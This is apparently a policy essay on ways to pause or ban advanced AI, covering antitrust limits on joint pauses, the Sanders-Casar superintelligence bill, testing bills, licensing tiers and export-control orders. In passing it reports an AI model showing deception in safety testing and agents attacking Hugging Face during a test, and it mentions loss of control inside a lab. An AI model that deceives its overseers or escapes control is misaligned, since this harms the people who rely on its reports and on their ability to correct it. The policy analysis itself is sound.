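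Google's response to ChatGPT is an example of a newcomer speeding up an incumbent. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but largely kept it from the public. Less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users. But Microsoft had funded OpenAI, so a ban on partnerships might have prevented that race.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Brennan and colleagues, who point out that the main developers hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, yet training runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Keeping the market concentrated would therefore not make development slow. Even so, access and separation remedies would probably speed up general AI somewhat, because they make it easier for more labs to train and sell the same kind of model.

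More labs would also make a voluntary pause harder to arrange. If each lab independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be 66% with four labs and 43% with eight.

### When competitors agree to stop

Antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

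Felstead applies antitrust law to a proposal by Alaga and Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it, and other labs would stop developing similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each lab decided for itself under public pressure, the legal risk would be low because the labs would have no agreement. A formal contract between the labs would carry the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back the others. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence of an agreement.

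A safety defence might fail even if a court weighed benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the danger were a catastrophe that could hurt people outside the market, but a lab could not rely on that.

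On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed a call for a slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published that day. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies in California six days later on behalf of other paying users. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

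The plaintiffs will have to show that four public statements amounted to an agreement, and probably that subscribers lost something as a result. But antitrust damages are tripled, so if a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, the companies would owe $1.44 billion.

Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. OpenAI did this when it paused training after the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI still released Astra that September.

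### Exemptions and the risk of a cartel

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

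Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that antitrust risk may deter even joint safety tests and information sharing. A Lawfare article suggests modelling a new antitrust exemption on the existing one for companies that exchange cybersecurity information. Such an exemption would protect labs that warned each other about a dangerous capability, but a promise to stop training would need a separate provision.

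Opponents fear that an exemption would protect a cartel. Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulations could shield them from newcomers (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), writing in a magazine critical of monopolies, similarly call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The worry has a precedent from 1969, when American carmakers settled a government suit alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls.

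The antitrust objection is strongest against a pause that would work. If only the leading labs stop, others can catch up, so the leaders will want the pause to cover everyone. But if the leaders can set terms for everyone, they can use those terms to keep newcomers out. An outside body could reduce that danger by setting the terms, publishing them and deciding when the pause ends.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. According to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a university research centre, the department and the FTC had already asked in February for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. Guidance would help with federal enforcers,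 but state attorneys general could still sue, as could private plaintiffs like those who brought the September suit.

Felstead argues that a law requiring labs to stop at a specified level of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. It would also take the decision away from the companies. The Future of Life Institute joined consumer groups such as Public Citizen in asking Senate leaders for binding government safety standards, in a September letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

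## Bans and training permits in the bills of 2026

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI. Companies could later resume that work with permission from a new federal department.

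### Whether the ban covers general AI

In their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people's cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because the definition included AI that only matches people, it would have made AGI illegal too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the summary came out. If Greg Brockman was right that Astra began the AGI era, the model already met this definition, and the new department would have had to supervise its destruction.

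The bill itself appears to be narrower. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise writes that the system must exceed human ability. A model that matched people at every task and beat them at a third would be an AGI but fall outside this definition.

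The bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This ban might apply to a model that is worse than people in most fields but extremely good at hacking or biology.

Casar also drew attention to a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the ban would cover models that companies have sold for more than a year. Apollo Research found deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Anthropic released the final version under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make such weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for.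 If the department did treat these abilities as forbidden, the ban would restrict general AI well before the definition of superintelligence did.

### From a pause to permits

Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold but lets developers above it continue after assessing and reporting their systems' risks. The American bill would require every leading US lab to stop training a successor to its best model. The pause would not cover most scientific models, since even ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took only about 10²⁴ operations to train. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

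The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and neither condition has a deadline. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it took over 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire most of its experts, and major federal rules often take more than a year to write. Neglecting the department would prolong the pause, so a president who disliked the bill could end the pause sooner by staffing the department with allies and having them write permissive rules.

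After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, a federal permit to operate. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the department's secretary would have complete access to the labs' data centres and digital systems, and could change the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology improved.

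An adjustable threshold addresses one of the main objections to compute caps, that better training methods make a fixed number obsolete. In its comments on a California report about frontier models, LawAI, a legal research institute, treats quick and regular updating as a core requirement for any such definition. But the power to adjust the threshold would also let an official decide what counts as a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the Attorney General to add drugs temporarily to the list of banned substances, partly because Congress had set criteria for doing so. The secretary's power would be easier to defend in court if the bill also set criteria, such as evidence that smaller training runs now produced the same dangerous abilities.

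The penalties are far heavier than those in any other AI law discussed so far. The government would dissolve a company that broke the ban or the pause, a punishment known as the "corporate death penalty". People could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Wilkins reports that employees could also be barred from the industry for ten years.

Unlike strict liability, these penalties apply even if the model does no harm. The company in the earlier example was worth $500 billion and stood to gain $50 billion from an AGI. If the government would dissolve it for training the model, the company would expect to lose money whenever its chance of being caught was above 10%. With so few companies able to do such large training runs, and with officials inside their data centres, the chance would probably be much higher.

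### Judging a model before it exists

Before training, an official or auditor would have only the developer's plan, but could compare the planned training compute with that of earlier models. Small experiments can also help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

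The official could not learn from that forecast which jobs the model will do better than people. In one example from OpenAI's report, scores on a reasoning test had been falling as models got larger, until GPT-4 did very well. The official could therefore approve a run in stages and have inspectors test the unfinished model before each new stage. This would catch some surprises, but a model usually gains further abilities from the reward-based training and tools its developer adds later.

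The official would also have to decide which people to compare the model with. Suppose the department drew up a list of 1,000 cognitive tasks, and a model beat the average worker at 600 of them but experts at only 300. The model would be an illegal superintelligence if compared with the average worker, but legal if compared with experts. Someone would also have to choose the tasks, and a developer whose model was near the line would want the list to include many that the model did badly.

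*The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a lawyer's post on LessWrong, warns that companies would find legal ways to reach nearly the same result as the one a law forbids. It therefore calls for a precise threshold, with penalties that companies can't treat as a cost of doing business. The Sanders-Casar bill has such a threshold in its permit rules. A prosecutor would need only the records of the training run to convict a company of training an advanced model without a charter, but would have to win an argument about human ability to convict it of building a superintelligence.

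The bill's effect on AGI would therefore depend mostly on how strictly the department judged applications. It could refuse every plan for a more capable general model, or it could approve an AGI if it did not expect the system to beat people at most tasks.

### Testing bills and a British ban

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would require less of developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over their code, training data, weights and details of the training. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying.

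A developer can comply with S. 2938 even if its model does badly in the tests, because its duty is to take part in them and provide information. The bill also would not stop training. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, about half a percent of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress and develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The bill could therefore lead to a later ban, based on evidence that Congress does not have now.

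The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is even weaker. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that following them would be voluntary.

In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026) and support international safeguards (IBTimes UK, *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Acting alone, Britain could restrict what Google DeepMind does at its London headquarters, but Google could still train models in its data centres abroad.

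Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose recommendations are much closer to the ethics critics' list. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator and for protections that cover the whole supply chain and life of an AI system. Sobel wants people to know when AI plays a part in decisions about them and to have a remedy when something goes wrong. None of these measures would prevent AGI, but a regulator with the staff and powers to enforce them would also help enforce a ban.

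The American bills combine proposals from ethics critics and safety advocates in different ways. Sanders and Casar share the ethics critics' objection to a handful of companies deciding everyone's future, but the summary of their bill includes no rule on stated purposes, training data or mergers. They take the compute threshold and the ban from safety advocates. Hawley's bill also uses a compute threshold, but it adds a requirement for access to training data, which ethics critics have wanted for years.

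### Aguirre's five tiers

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* includes a licensing plan that relies less on compute. The plan sorts systems by how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have to a high degree, and puts any system above his compute caps in a separate tier.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
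| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a low risk of major harm, plus proof of control and an off switch that nobody can remove |
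| 4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP for training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

AlphaFold, which is expert at one task, would be in tier 1. A chatbot that answered at expert level but left every action to its user would be in tier 2, where most of the audits that ethics critics want would begin. An AGI would be in tier 3, where no developer could currently meet Aguirre's standard of proof. He would in effect ban AGI unless a developer could show that its system was safe.

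The tiers have the same timing problem as the Sanders-Casar definition. A developer needs approval before training a tier 3 system but only has to register a tier 2 system, so it has a reason to predict that its next model will lack autonomy. If customers then turn the model into an agent, it moves up a tier after the developer has the weights. An authority could reduce this problem by treating any large general model as tier 3 unless the developer showed otherwise, much as Aguirre's liability rule makes developers prove that they qualify for a safe harbour.

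### Prospects after the midterm elections

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. The outgoing Republican Congress had mostly promoted the AI industry. On 4 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on her party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party plans many AI bills for January 2027.

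None of the American bills is close to passing. Hawley's bill had two cosponsors, one from each party, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since its referral to committee on the day he introduced it. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January, including Sanders's moratorium on data centres, will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

The Sanders-Casar bill would then need nearly every Democrat, and Wilkins reports that moderates have not decided whether to support it. Most bills also need 60 of 100 senators to end debate. President Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A full ban therefore looks very unlikely before he leaves office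 in January 2029, unless a much worse incident than the July attack changes his mind.

Narrower measures have a better chance of passing. Hawley is a Republican, and the chip bills have shown that Congress can attach AI rules to the annual defence bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that opposition to data centres also crosses party lines, with Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, on the same side. Compulsory testing or reporting could plausibly pass with some Republican votes. Neither would stop an AGI, but both would help a later government that wanted to stop one.

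The British government has said that a ban is not the right approach. A bill from an MP outside the government rarely becomes law without ministers' support, so Sobel's bill has little chance unless ministers change their minds. The government is still divided over how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

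### The June order against Anthropic

The Trump administration opposes a licensing law, but on 12 June 2026 its Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let the company restore them on 1 July.

The department's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. The act can also affect customers in the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there counts as an export. A company that can't check the citizenship of every user may have to cut off all of them.

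The order stopped Anthropic from selling access to two finished models. Anthropic kept the weights and went on developing new models. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The withdrawal lasted only nineteen days, so it is weak evidence about what a long one would do. A company that lost its best products for a year would have much less money for training. But the case shows that an American government can remove a model from the market quickly and without a new law.

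Other companies have faced the same pressure, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that June set up a framework, which it called voluntary, that lets the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

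Supporters of a permit law can therefore argue that a free market is no longer the alternative to licensing. Under a statute, companies would know the threshold in advance and could challenge a refusal in court. Opponents can argue that officials already use broad powers in unexpected ways and that Congress should not give them more.

### Lost benefits and a larger jump later

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation, made the general case against precaution in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2019). It argues that rules based on speculative harms slow the invention and use of AI, which harms economic growth, American competitiveness and social progress. A ban would do the most harm of this kind. If AI discovers a drug too late to save people it would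 have cured, their deaths matter as much as deaths from an accident, even though nobody can identify them.

That loss can be weighed against the risk. Suppose more advanced AI would save a million lives a year, so that a two-year pause would lose two million. If the alternative was some chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the pause would save more lives than it lost as long as it reduced that chance by more than 0.025 percentage points. People who think the danger is real will consider that a very low threshold, but those who think it is science fiction won't accept that the chance is even that high, and no experiment can measure it.

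A pause could also fail to reduce the risk. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and training methods kept improving threefold a year, developers would come out of a two-year pause with nearly seven times as many chips and methods nine times as efficient. They could then jump in one step to the equivalent of about 60 times today's compute, with less time to notice problems. The charters would partly address this because the department could make developers take smaller steps, a protection missing from a pause that simply expired.

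Another objection concerns China. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, thought that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

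Casar answers that the United States should ban superintelligence and seek agreements with other countries, as it did during the Cold War, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The bill would make that official policy and direct the new department to work on it with the State Department. A domestic ban might make such talks easier, since China would have less reason to suspect that the Americans wanted only China to stop. But the United States could no longer offer to stop in exchange for concessions, because it would already have done so.

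In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders answers the charge of extremism by noting that Meta and OpenAI both promised to stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Some employees of these companies now support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

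### Resilience instead of a ban

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object on different grounds in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

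Resilience here means that society can absorb an attack or an accident and recover from it. Hospitals can patch their software, laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA, and governments can prepare for large job losses. Unlike any ban, these measures work against a model from any country, including one trained in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting AI to a few approved developers could even make society less resilient, by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. That is a serious objection to charters, which large companies could get more easily than small ones.

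Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest for harms that spread as people adopt AI, such as unemployment or fraud. It is weaker for a loss of control inside a lab, which can happen before anyone outside adopts the system. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, came during a test, before any customer had used the agents. A supporter of the ban can accept every measure they recommend and still think that a pause would give hospitals the years they need to patch their systems.
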